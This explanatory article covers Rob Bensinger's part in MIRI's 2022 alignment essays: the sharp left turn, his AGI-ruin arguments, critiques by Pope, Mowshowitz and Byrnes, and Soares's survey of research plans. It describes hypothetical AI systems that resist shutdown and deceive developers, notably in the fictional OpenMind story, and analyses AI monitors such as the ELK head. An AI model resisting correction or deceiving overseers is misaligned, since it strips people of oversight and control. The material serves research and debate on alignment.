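# Rob Bensinger and MIRI's 2022 posts on the AI alignment problem

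## What Bensinger did for MIRI's 2022 posts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 and remains its best-known writer. In 2022, Nate Soares was its executive director and Rob Bensinger worked there on communications. That year MIRI staff published a series of essays, mostly on LessWrong, a forum many AI safety researchers read. In them, Soares and Yudkowsky argued that most AI safety research missed the problem most likely to kill everyone. Bensinger edited some of these essays, wrote others on his colleagues' behalf and argued with readers in the comments, so it takes some care to tell which views were his.

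In these essays, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can master fields such as physics and bioengineering without separate training on each task. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Capabilities are what the system can do, regardless of its aims. An AI that writes flawless code for a purpose nobody wanted has strong capabilities and poor alignment. Generalization is how far something learned in training carries over to situations unlike the training. As an example, Soares notes in *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022) that humans landed on the Moon even though evolution never selected our ancestors for skill at rocket engineering. Much of the 2022 dispute was about whether an AI's alignment would carry over as well as its capabilities.

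### The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

Before the essays appeared, MIRI debated researchers from other organisations in chatrooms between September and November 2021, then published the logs. The *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* page on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the main participants and their employers: Yudkowsky of MIRI; Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute; Rohin Shah of DeepMind; Richard Ngo, who had since moved to OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Soares also took part.

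MIRI's overview of the series begins with Ngo and Yudkowsky, who argued in September about "pivotal acts", actions that would stop any future AGI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky held that an AI strong enough to enable such an act would have to search through possible futures for plans that work, and that this kind of search is dangerous by default. Ngo doubted that this idea predicted much about real systems, and put some hope in training AI on bounded tasks with human feedback. Yudkowsky also debated the speed of AI progress with Christiano, who thought the essential technology already existed and would gain influence gradually as developers scaled it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that its arrival would probably take the world by surprise. In the last debate, in November, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed why alignment might generalize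 less readily than capabilities, which became the subject of Soares's June 2022 post.

*2021 MIRI Conversations* credits Bensinger with editing and posting the series, and Matthew Graves with helping on the formatting. The editing was light, and MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". MIRI published them so that outsiders could see the disagreements more or less as they happened. Bensinger also spoke occasionally in the debates, and the final log includes comments from him. MIRI's blog lists him as the author of several logs in which Yudkowsky, Christiano, Ngo and Shah do nearly all the talking, so the bylines don't reliably show who spoke.

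MIRI released the last log, the one with Shah, on 28 February 2022. In its newsletter the next day, MIRI invited readers to put questions to Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah on LessWrong, and said the five were most likely to answer on Wednesday 2 March. Bensinger, who was not on that list, also answered questions and copied over replies from the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Bensinger's list of open questions

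One reader, posting as Signer, asked what the debates had been for. As far as Signer could tell, nearly everyone involved already thought scaling up AI had a more than 5% chance of killing us all. Signer suggested that this was reason enough to work on global coordination, whatever the exact figure.

Shah answered that he had been trying to learn how other people modelled the problem, not to settle on a probability. He said that a new model he actually believed could redirect his research for years, and that Yudkowsky's seemed to imply his current research was useless. Bensinger agreed with Shah about the purpose. In his reply, which the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* question thread preserves in full, he called caring about the risk at all "a pretty small (albeit indispensable) step", since many decisions depend on something other than whether AGI is risky. He then listed the important questions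 on which he thought people in the field disagreed a lot. The copy of the thread with the full list omits commenters' names, but *What is AI alignment about?* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna dated 3 March, reproduces the list and credits Bensinger with compiling it.

He sorted the questions under five headings:

- Alignment: how hard the problem is, and in what way. It might be hard like writing a secure operating system that works on the first try, or hard like the engineering side of the Manhattan Project, or both. He also asked which research directions might be useful and which plans had a chance of working.
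- Deployment: what the first AGI systems should aim at, and whether to think in terms of one large disruptive act or of a slow roll-out of regulations and agreements among a few large actors.
- Information spread: how much secrecy researchers need around ideas that could also speed up capabilities.
- Path to AGI: whether AGI is just a scaled-up version of systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, or needs insights that nobody has yet had. Under this heading he also asked how far off AGI is, how continuous progress will be, whether hardware or software is the bottleneck, how much data and computing power AGI will need, and whether it will come from deep learning or from some newer approach. He asked too whether people should expect "warning shots", early accidents that alert the world in time, and whether humanity can choose among different routes.
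- Actors: whether a large company, a start-up, an academic group or a government will get there first, and whether governments can play a useful part.

More than half of the entries fall under the path to AGI. That is a high proportion for a list about disagreements over safety, but it fits the debates Bensinger had just edited, where Christiano and Yudkowsky spent several sessions on how fast and how predictably AI would advance. He puts rival answers side by side without picking between them, so the list is much better evidence of how he saw the dispute than of his own position in it. In the "hard bits" post four months later, Soares took up Bensinger's question about which research directions are potentially useful.

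Signer was not persuaded, and wrote that reconciling everyone's models would surely help with an eventual solution, but that spreading the basic warning more widely seemed like a better use of effort.

Bensinger did take sides elsewhere in the session. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, had raised the case of a secret military lab that accidentally builds a single misaligned AGI in a world where almost everyone else's systems are well behaved. The question was whether that one system could crush all the others. A reader pointed to an experiment with AI players of the board game Hex, in which a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three. If real conflicts worked like that, the side with more resources would have the better odds. In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread, Bensinger replied that attack has the advantage for physical reasons. He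 argued that nobody can build a shield tougher than the strongest shield-destroying technology, and that extra intelligence mostly gives a system more time in which to strike first.

The reader replied that the United States and Russia coexist because neither can be sure of destroying the other's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Bensinger had considered this objection and related ones, including that two AGIs might deter each other by threatening severe damage short of destruction, or that one might flee into space. He thought mutual destruction was not a real option because each AGI could survive by launching copies of itself off the planet. He also argued that nuclear deterrence between humans works partly because governments care about their citizens and do not want to trade their lives for power. The reader conceded the point about total destruction but maintained that if neither AGI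 could be confident of winning, both might still prefer a settlement to a costly war. The exchange, in which Bensinger defends a bleak view with his own arguments, is a better sample of his reasoning than anything in the edited logs.

Bensinger also answered frankly when someone asked whether MIRI planned to hire programmers. He said it was hiring only a little and was short of people who could come up with promising new alignment ideas, by far the top priority, and of executives who could run large alignment projects mostly on their own. He pointed other engineers towards Redwood Research, a separate alignment group.

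### Who wrote what in 2022

The AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, collects MIRI's write-ups from the months that followed under the title *2022 MIRI Alignment Discussion* (2022). It includes Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* and both of the Soares posts at the centre of this dispute. Those two posts and two more essays from December each open with a short note on who did the work, and the notes differ a good deal.

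Soares's *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn*, published in June, argues that an AI's capabilities will at some point outrun its alignment. In the opening note, Soares explains that he split the text off from a larger post of his with help from Bensinger, "who also rearranged some pieces and added some text to smooth things out". Soares was not very happy with the result but published it because he thought it was better than nothing. Bensinger posted it for him because Soares was travelling.

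Bensinger influenced the order of the argument and some of its wording. The argument itself is by Soares, who writes in the first person throughout and gives his name in the first line. Readers cannot tell which sentences Bensinger added, because the text does not mark them.

*On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) followed on 12 July and reviewed other people's research proposals. Its credit to Bensinger is shorter, "some help and editing", and comes after the words "As usual". If Soares meant this literally, Bensinger helped him regularly, probably with other posts of the period too. But "some help" could mean anything from fixing commas to suggesting a paragraph, and there is no basis for crediting Bensinger with the verdicts on particular researchers.

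At the start of December, Rob Bensinger wrote a post himself, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. He introduces it as his write-up of a point Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast, that Anthropic and DeepMind should publish their alignment plans as OpenAI had done. He adds that Soares helped with the editing and endorses the main points. Bensinger makes clear whose view is whose. He reports Yudkowsky's impression that neither company had a plan at all, and in a footnote gives Soares's milder guess that individuals at the two companies might have plans, or pieces of plans, on which the organisation had not agreed. In his own voice, he admits that nobody had shown the companies a draft, so the information might be wrong or out of date, and writes, "My hope is that we're completely wrong!"

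*Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, published on 7 December, gives opinions on the companies building AGI and on whether they should pause. Bensinger wrote most of this post too, working from Soares's notes. He says he presented it as a paraphrase because Soares had no time to put everything into his own words and because the push to publish came mostly from Yudkowsky and himself. Yudkowsky wanted MIRI to praise OpenAI's recent post about its plans, while Bensinger wanted to share more of MIRI's thinking about AGI companies. The decision to publish was therefore partly Bensinger's, which can't be said of the June and July posts.

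Bensinger labels the opinions in the essay as he goes, which makes it unusually easy to tell whose they are. Not all of them are his, so "Bensinger argues" is not always an accurate attribution. He uses "Nate thinks" to report Soares's views, such as that OpenAI takes the danger about as seriously as DeepMind does and perhaps a little less seriously than Anthropic. He uses "Nate and I think" for views he shares, including the harshest judgement in the essay, that OpenAI, DeepMind and similar organisations do harm overall because they bring AGI closer. He attributes one belief to "MIRI leadership" rather than to himself or Soares, that never building AGI would forfeit nearly all of the future's value.

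Most of his comments have no such labels, so they fall under the general rule on his forum profile. There, Bensinger gives his job as "Communications @ MIRI" and says that his posts and comments reflect his own views, and not necessarily his employer's, unless he indicates otherwise. He does indicate otherwise in the December notes, but not in his replies in the March question session, so his claims about attack and defence in that session count as his own, even where Yudkowsky would have made the same ones.

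The profile adds in brackets, "Though we agree about an awful lot", and Bensinger's other posts support this. In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky described the outlook for AI as "incredibly grim" and said that he had no promising research ideas likely to change it. Bensinger wrote that he basically agreed, but he objected to readers taking "very dire" to mean "hopeless". So when the same claim appears in a post by Soares and a comment by Bensinger, it is fair to conclude that Bensinger believed it, but not that he thought of it first.

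## The argument that capabilities will outrun alignment

The best-known claim that Bensinger helped to publish is Soares's prediction, in the June 2022 post, that an AI's capabilities will at some point start to generalize far beyond its training while its alignment does not. Soares calls this point the "sharp left turn" and thinks every workable alignment plan will probably have to deal with it. In 2023 Bensinger published two arguments of his own for expecting disaster, and they rely much less on the sharp left turn.

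### How the argument runs

Soares starts by guessing that some team will build an AGI capable enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. People often object that a government or other large actor would have a slightly weaker AI first and could keep the newcomer in check. Soares answers with the one real case of intelligence developing, in which natural selection eventually produced humans, whose machines fly faster and higher and carry more than any other animal can. He lists the usual replies, including that humans owe their edge to culture and that nothing already inside our culture could beat us the same way. He then declines to argue the point further, so this part of the case is a forecast supported by one historical example.

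The forecast doesn't require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be smarter and the smarter version does the same again. Soares accepts that as one way the sharp left turn could happen. But humans became far more capable than chimpanzees even though they understand too little of their own minds to redesign them.

Soares argues that capabilities would spread widely because they have an "attractor well". An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points, as marbles dropped anywhere in a bowl roll to the bottom. In his view, many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure that applies across tasks. An AI pushed far enough on varied tasks should therefore become generally competent, an outcome that natural selection produced without foresight.

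Becoming more capable doesn't determine what a system is trying to achieve, which Soares calls a free parameter. Good planning is as useful to an AI that wants to cover the Earth in paperclips as to one that wants to cure malaria. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that feedback from the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its aims. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which training corrects. But an AI can behave well on every training example while pursuing an aim that would produce results its makers would hate in other situations.

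Greater capability also gives the system reasons to override its restraints. An AI can rarely achieve its aim if someone has switched it off, so almost any aim conflicts with a trained habit of accepting shutdown. Soares expects a system that reasons well to discard such habits, much as people stop making old arithmetic mistakes once they learn arithmetic properly.

One commenter on the post argued that an AI might become superhuman at science long before it starts resisting shutdown, even if doing science and pursuing goals consistently draw on the same basic structure. The commenter compared this to the equivalence of matter and energy. Nobody before the industrial revolution should have concluded from it that people with plenty of energy would soon be creating matter in bulk, because even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy to make. The June post gives no estimate of how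 capable at science an AI would have to be before it began resisting shutdown. A long gap would give researchers very capable help before the danger arrived.

### OpenMind and the human precedent

Soares illustrates the argument with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and other simulated worlds. The systems readily pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. OpenMind teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and to leave the landscape in Minecraft largely intact, as practice for having little impact. It also gives them moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and they learn the right answers as easily as they learn anything else. The team concludes that it got lucky and that alignment was easy.

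Then one system takes the turn. OpenMind had also trained it out of the habit of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. This lesson carries over to new circumstances because recognizing bad situations is useful whatever the system wants. The training to accept shutdown doesn't carry over, because being shut down would usually keep the system from getting what it wants. The system now wants to stay on and will deceive the team if that helps. Soares wrote the ending himself, so the story adds no evidence, but it illustrates his prediction that a system could pass every test OpenMind thought to set and still fail afterwards.

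OpenMind thought it had solved two problems that Soares considers central: directing a capable AI at a chosen objective, and corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky's "strawberry problem" combines them in one task, which is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying cells takes great capability. If the AI makes strawberries and not something else, its makers can direct it. If it then stops, it is either corrigible or very well attuned to what humans mean by doing nothing.

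Soares uses evolution as a real case of good behaviour that failed to carry over. Natural selection favoured ancestors with high inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on genes through their own children and other relatives. Our ancestors served that end without knowing it. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Once humans could understand genetic fitness, they could have started doing both for its sake, but they invented contraception. In this analogy, natural selection is the training process, humans are the AI and genetic fitness is the aim the developers intended. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

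### What would count as evidence

In a footnote, Soares responds to the complaint that his theory seems impossible to refute because it says an AI will pass every test until it is too late. He says in advance that if GPT models learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, he will regard that as "not much evidence either way". He expects AI to improve on various measures of alignment before capabilities outrun alignment, and thinks this will create false confidence. He compares this to chimpanzees, which follow human cues more easily than squirrels do. He sees that as no reason to expect a cleverer chimpanzee to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes.

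He also says a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind by undermining the model. So might AI passing certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he can't specify them and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them. Full superintelligence without a turn would certainly convince him, but too late to redirect his work. He is much more precise about what evidence wouldn't change his mind than about what would. He thinks we have already seen most of the advance evidence we are going to get, so he concedes that people who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it's too late.

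Soares sees alignment as a normal scientific problem of the kind humanity has solved many times. Readers often think he considers it extraordinarily hard, which he calls "flatly false" and one of his least favourite misconceptions about his views. He grants that intelligence may be more complicated than physics, but notes that introspection gives us some access to a working mind. He thinks the unusual difficulty is that we probably have to master the subject before spending much time with AGIs, because we'd be likely to kill ourselves by accident within a few years of having them. Even this doesn't make him lose hope. He is pessimistic mainly because he believes almost nobody is working on the central problems.

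He thinks it is silly to seek mathematical proof that an AGI is safe. He would call one safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also rejects the argument that we should work on AI risk even if the probability is tiny, because he thinks it is very large.

*Sharp Left Turn*, a later commentary on the post, describes another misreading. Many people in the field thought Soares was observing that capabilities have so far generalized further than alignment. He was instead proposing a mechanism by which alignment breaks, so the record to date alone can't confirm or refute his proposal.

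### Bensinger's two versions

In April 2023 MIRI published Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which gives ten reasons for his worry. He had been sending people to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, but that was fairly long and focused on specific technical problems. His first reason is the power of what he calls STEM-level AGI, meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. He expects such systems to overtake human scientists almost at once. People struggle to multiply modest numbers in their heads, for example, while engineers can build AI specifically for mathematics and give it more computing power. He argues that any one of several such advantages would be enough to put AI ahead.

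Bensinger then makes an argument that is missing from the June post. He says that the danger lies in plans, and that people are mistaken to look for it in something murky about "agents" or self-awareness. He considers all the plans that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, meaning software that runs a copy of a human brain at high speed. If you picked one at random and carried it out, he thinks it would very probably kill everyone. Succeeding at something so hard usually requires acquiring knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Plans are also more likely to succeed if they include gathering resources and removing threats, and humans are both a resource and a threat. He grants that some successful plans would be safe, but thinks the vast majority would not.

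This matters only if real AI resembles a random plan in some important way. Bensinger thinks current methods are leading to AI that does, because AI lacks the complicated machinery in human brains that keeps people's plans within familiar bounds. He admits in a footnote that a random plan is not a particularly good approximation of a machine-learning system. The comparison looks like the weakest step in his case, because developers don't pick plans at random and language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. He answers that an AI can predict humans without being like them, just as a person can model clouds without being like a cloud.

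Another of Bensinger's ten reasons, which would apply to almost any ambitious software, is that complex new programs tend to fail in ways their makers didn't foresee. He thinks this alone justifies great concern if the program has to work. The sharp left turn appears only as a reference under the sixth reason, that nobody currently knows how to do alignment. Bensinger thinks each difficulty could be overcome individually, but that together they make the outlook very dark.

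The following month he wrote a more formal version, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard argument with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, warns that nobody at MIRI actually reached their view by a neat deduction. He published it without waiting for his colleagues' endorsement and describes it as his own attempt. It runs roughly as follows:

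1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, a STEM-level AGI that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. Without such breakthroughs, these systems won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make early STEM-level AGIs capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
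4. If neither kind of breakthrough is likely to come in time, it follows that early STEM-level AGI will very probably kill everyone.
5. Neither kind is likely to come in time.

He usually uses "early" to mean within five years of when a developer correctly recognises that it can build such a system within a year.

Soares's argument requires an AI that seems aligned and then stops being so. Bensinger's conclusion follows even if the AI never seemed aligned, or if its capabilities grew without a sudden leap. In Bensinger's May argument, the sharp left turn is one of many reasons supporting part of the second premise, that it is hard to give an early AGI even the few goals it would need to avoid disaster. Bensinger also relies on claims about society that Soares's four steps leave out. He expects the technology to spread within months or years, and someone to use it carelessly even if the first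 developers are careful.

This protects Bensinger from some objections to the turn but exposes him to others. His first three premises describe only what will happen "as a strong default". He acknowledges that a critic could accept all three and still deny that together they make disaster very likely. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only about a 51% chance that all three were true. Bensinger replies that he could switch to a probabilistic argument or define "strong default" as strong enough for the conclusion to follow, but the second option assumes what the critic disputes.

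Commenters on the May post disputed some of its premises. One argued that an AGI would have reason to kill humans only once it could replace all the human work that keeps it running, which takes much more than scientific ability. Another argued that Bensinger overrated intelligence, since developing new technology also requires slow physical experiments. Asked what STEM-level meant, Bensinger suggested comparing the AI with perhaps the top 5% of Americans who have science or engineering doctorates. He also offered a looser test, whether the system could eventually build a superintelligence given enough time, data and equipment. He thinks top human scientists would pass this test, but a million chimpanzees would fail even with billions of years, unless they evolved different minds in that time.

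### Does evolution support the argument?

Soares uses evolution to support two claims, that capabilities can leap and that aims don't keep up. Commenters on his post disputed the second. One pointed out that humans are among the most successful species by genetic measures, and that contraception can be compatible with fitness, since having unwanted children often doesn't maximise it. Another noted that biologists usually measure fitness relative to the rest of the species, which makes it unclear what it would mean for evolution to optimise a whole species for it. A further objection was that evolution didn't set human values directly but built the brain's reward system, and that people then acquire values over a lifetime of learning. On this view, the useful comparison for AI is between that reward system and the values people end up with.

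The AI researcher Quintin Pope challenged the claim about capabilities in a 2023 essay that won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes and disputes the essay in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Pope attributes the human leap to culture. Before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died, and only slow genetic change carried over. Culture let each generation keep some of what the last had learned, which made progress vastly faster. He argues that AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, because developers already preserve what their systems learn.

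Pope says an AI would repeat the human leap for the same reasons only if developers deliberately created a learning process inside the main one, with an objective that doesn't mention human values. They would also have to give it billions of times more optimization power than the main process and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to building a car with landmines for hubcaps. He still thinks AI could advance very fast, by doing AI research or gathering its own training data, but he expects existing alignment methods to mostly keep working if it does.

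Mowshowitz finds these conditions much too strict. He sees no reason why the inner process must be deliberate, or why it would need billions of times more power when being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. Supervision would only have to be inadequate, not absent. He also thinks that AI improving AI closely resembles humans teaching other humans, which Pope himself credits for the leap. Finally, he argues that we would surely worry less about AI if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, so what actually happened must be some reason to worry more.

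He is right about that, but it may not be evidence of much. If culture would have produced the human leap whether or not intelligence generally tends to leap, the leap is little evidence of such a tendency. Mowshowitz's comparison of AI research with human teaching is stronger because it identifies a process that could make AI progress very fast. But it doesn't show that alignment would break, and the sharp left turn requires both very fast progress and a failure of alignment.

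People often say that we might align AI even though evolution failed to align humans, because engineers have tools that evolution lacked. In his April post, Bensinger adds that the same tools should also help engineers make AI more capable. He uses evolution to show how far general intelligence can reach, but his argument about dangerous plans would still hold if Pope were entirely right.

### Byrnes's review of both sides

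Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in January 2025 in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons, but thinks Pope leaves out much of what makes human progress possible. Pope emphasises how much information humans pass on, while Byrnes says that people also have to select the good ideas and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the point at which AI can do all of this by itself, in any field and without limit. He expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run.

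He judged that the public models of early 2025 had not reached that point. Success in mathematics alone wouldn't show that they had, because software can check a proof perfectly, but nothing can do the same for a business plan or a military strategy.

Instead of evolution, Byrnes proposes a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them an aversion to pain, a taste for sugar and a powerful ability to learn, tests them in Africa and then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring video games from their sofas. They created options she never tested for. Ev stands for the programmers, and the drives she installs stand for the rewards they choose. This version doesn't depend on the moment when culture first appeared, since Byrnes expects another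 100,000 years would surprise Ev even more.

Byrnes summarises Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace as arguing that Ev should be pleased, because humans still have children, haven't died out and may yet colonise the universe. He replies that this depends on exactly what Ev wanted, which nobody can say because she is fictional. He thinks the important point is that she would be surprised, and that AI developers might be too.

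He takes seriously the opposing argument from Beren Millidge and Pope that alignment should generalize further than capabilities, because people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Byrnes, for instance, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes anyone making one. An AI that had absorbed such preferences could apply them to things no human knows how to do. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an AI's motives would stay the same while it kept discovering new ideas and options.

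Byrnes considers three reasons to think they might. People could stay involved at every step, as they do with current models, but he expects developers to build AI that works without them. An obedient AI might confine its new abilities to the task it is given. He thinks the outcome in that case is neither safe by default nor doomed. Developers might also do better than Ev by examining the AI's internal workings and shaping its motives directly. He doesn't rule this out, but leans towards pessimism overall.

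A reader objected that language models learn about human wishes in far more detail than Ev could convey through a handful of drives, and that they improve gradually enough for developers to fix problems as they arise. Byrnes answered that the turn hasn't happened yet, so no one can tell from today's models whether good motives would survive it. His version is therefore as hard to test in advance as Soares's.

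## Why MIRI said most research plans missed the problem

If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, an alignment method has to keep working after an AI has become far more capable than it was in training. In his July 2022 post on the "hard bits" of alignment, Soares went through more than a dozen research proposals and thought most would not meet this requirement, even if they achieved everything their authors hoped for.

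### The test

Soares judges each plan by supposing that it succeeds completely, then asking whether anyone would know how to keep an AGI aimed at a chosen goal through the sharp left turn. Because this test leaves out the plan's chance of success, he can and does praise research that he expects to fail. He also thinks that solving this problem is necessary but not sufficient, so a plan could pass the test and still leave much undone.

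Soares's example of a chosen goal is turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This is easier than the strawberry problem because the AI never has to stop, and because diamond is only carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. Soares thinks we have basically no idea how to build an AI that pursues even this goal. Developers could train a system to make diamond-like things in many settings, but he doesn't expect that aim to survive the sharp left turn.

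He uses the diamond example against Truthful AI, a proposal he associates with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI systems were truthful, people could simply ask them whether they were plotting anything. But truth is much harder to pin down than diamond, since it depends on what the operators believe and on which ways of translating an AI's concepts into human ones count as manipulative. Anyone who could keep an AGI truthful through the turn would already know how to keep it aimed at something as simple as diamond. So the plan needs a solution to the hard problem before it can start. (Cotton-Barratt answered that he had never meant Truthful AI to solve it.)

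Some plans try to avoid the problem. Eric Drexler proposes splitting AI into narrow services, none of which has goals about the future. Soares expects that either the services would lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, or one of them would have enough of it to bring the whole problem back.

Other plans assume the problem won't arise. Vivek Hebbar, another researcher, had suggested to Soares that each correction in training teaches an AI a little about how to succeed and a little about what to want, so an AI trained on a good enough objective should become capable and aligned together. Soares replied that this holds only if all of the AI's abilities come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, much as modern humans get theirs more from culture and textbooks than from genes. His reply depends on this comparison with humans, which Pope criticized the following year, so anyone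 who agrees with Pope has little reason to accept it.

Most of these exchanges are imaginary, and Soares wrote both sides. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some proposals, and he checked only a few of the dialogues with the people concerned because checking delayed publication. A later reviewer on LessWrong said they would be embarrassed to criticise made-up paraphrases when they could quote what researchers had published. Another reader replied that vetting every section would have made such a broad survey far too much work. Both points are fair, but Soares's verdicts apply to the plans as he understood them, and he based his understanding of several people's plans on conversations he only partly remembered.

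### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the Alignment Research Center's problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, even where humans can't check. Soares attributes his version of the plan to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano was on holiday when Soares last tried to understand it. Developers would train three systems:

1. The AI that is meant to grow into an AGI.
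2. An "ELK head", which learns to read that AI's knowledge and can tell the developers as soon as it starts to contemplate deception.
3. An adversary, which uses what the ELK head finds to bring out the bad behaviour during training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal settings to improve its performance, can then remove it.

The plan rests on the hope that if gradient descent can build a mind, some similar procedure can decode it.

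If the AGI takes the sharp left turn with all this in place, flaws in its aims that never mattered before suddenly do, and the developers have to remove them. Soares expects two difficulties. The AGI may have gained its new abilities by some route other than gradient descent, in which case gradient descent may not correct it easily or quickly. The ELK head may also no longer be able to interpret the AGI's thinking. He compares this to scientists scanning the brains of our ancestors throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex and plan to deal with the hunger instinct later, once the animals are clever enough to grasp genetic fitness. Then the animals invent language and start thinking about topology, and a scanner that could show what a primate was seeing doesn't help much in understanding these new thoughts.

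The ELK head might keep up, but a system that can decode an alien mind is probably very capable itself, and may have needed its own sharp left turn to become so. The developers would then have to keep the ELK head honest through that turn, the same difficulty that defeated Truthful AI.

This is the best argument in the post, because it would apply to almost any plan in which one AI monitors another. But it assumes the turn is fairly abrupt. If the AGI improved slowly enough for developers to retrain and check the ELK head at each stage, the dilemma would be much less threatening. Soares more or less grants this when he complains that the plan assumes most gains come from "the slow grind of gradient descent". His verdict on ELK therefore depends on whether he is right to forecast an abrupt turn.

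### Natural abstractions and Bensinger's question

John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis holds that different minds converge on the same concepts because the world favours them. If so, concepts may share a format, and a researcher who mastered it could find the concepts inside an AGI and perhaps choose one for it to pursue. The method might still work after the sharp left turn, because it relies on facts about the world rather than on how the AI happened to think during training.

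Soares doubts the version of the hypothesis that the plan depends on and doesn't expect the research to succeed. The plan still passes his test because success would solve a large part of the problem. He notes with some regret that Wentworth was by then spending most of his time on a theory of human values instead. Michael Cohen, commenting under Soares's post, is more pessimistic. He argues that researchers would also have to learn how a given mind represents each abstraction, and he suspects there are very many equally natural ways to do so.

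When Bensinger read a draft of the post, he asked why Wentworth's proposal counted as an attack on the central problem when Drexler's *Language for Intelligent Machines* did not. The two look alike because both involve finding a good medium for expressing concepts.

Soares answered that Drexler's and Wentworth's plans are for different situations. As he understands Drexler, the language would let narrow AI components help people without being expressive enough to make the components dangerous. Humans with such tools might end the period of danger before anyone had to use an AI that had taken the turn, but Soares thinks somebody else's unrestricted AI would destroy the world first. Wentworth's plan is for an AI that has already taken the turn. It would identify the AI's concepts in a way that still works while the AI's whole picture of the world changes.

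Soares left the question and his answer in the published text, so this is one of the few places where readers can see what Bensinger's editing did. Without that exchange, the post would distinguish much less clearly between solving the problem and avoiding it.

### The tally

In a footnote, Soares sorts the proposals he has discussed:

| Soares's verdict | Number | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a part of the hard problem | About 3 | Research supported by MIRI, including work by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant |
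| Might help with the core difficulty if it succeeds far beyond his expectations | 1, or perhaps 2 | Natural abstractions; possibly very ambitious interpretability |
| Might make AI a little safer if other research solves the core difficulty | About 2 | Concept extrapolation; interpretability as people currently practise it |
| Assumes the problem away or hopes to avoid it | 9 or more | Truthful AI; ELK; AI services; Evan Hubinger's search for a training method that yields capable and aligned AI together; Ngo and Shah's general approach; Hebbar's argument; the hope that deference and low impact are easy targets to hit; political agreements; genetically enhanced "superbabies" |

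MIRI supports everything in the top row, which is awkward. Soares says this is because MIRI funds, or offers to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thinks would help if it succeeded. That explains the pattern but doesn't make his judgement more independent. Still, he isn't generous to MIRI's researchers. He would expect their work to take a century at the pace of the previous decade, and he says he tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed.

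Soares was a little surprised, and pleased, that so many proposals in the tally had some bearing on the problem. But the tally doesn't show how many people worked on each proposal, and he thinks the large majority of the field's hours went to work that didn't address the problem. He predicted "death by problem not assailed", but said he would start to like humanity's odds if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated plans as relevant as Wentworth's, even if he doubted each one.

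### The exchange with Armstrong and Gorman

One part of the post uses real quotations. Soares couldn't work out Stuart Armstrong's views from his published writing, so he showed the draft to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman, who asked him to use their own words. That part includes Bensinger's longest contribution to the post, a reply he first made to Armstrong on Twitter.

Armstrong works on concept extrapolation, also called value extrapolation, which means extending human concepts and values correctly to new situations. He argued that it is easy to give an AI examples of safe and dangerous behaviour, but that a rule that separates those examples tends to fail on other cases. He expected superintelligence soon after the first AGI, leaving little time to fix anything, so he wanted to sell "alignment as a service" for the limited AI of the day. Companies would pay for systems that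 become cautious and ask for guidance when a case is ambiguous, and Armstrong would gradually upgrade the service into full alignment.

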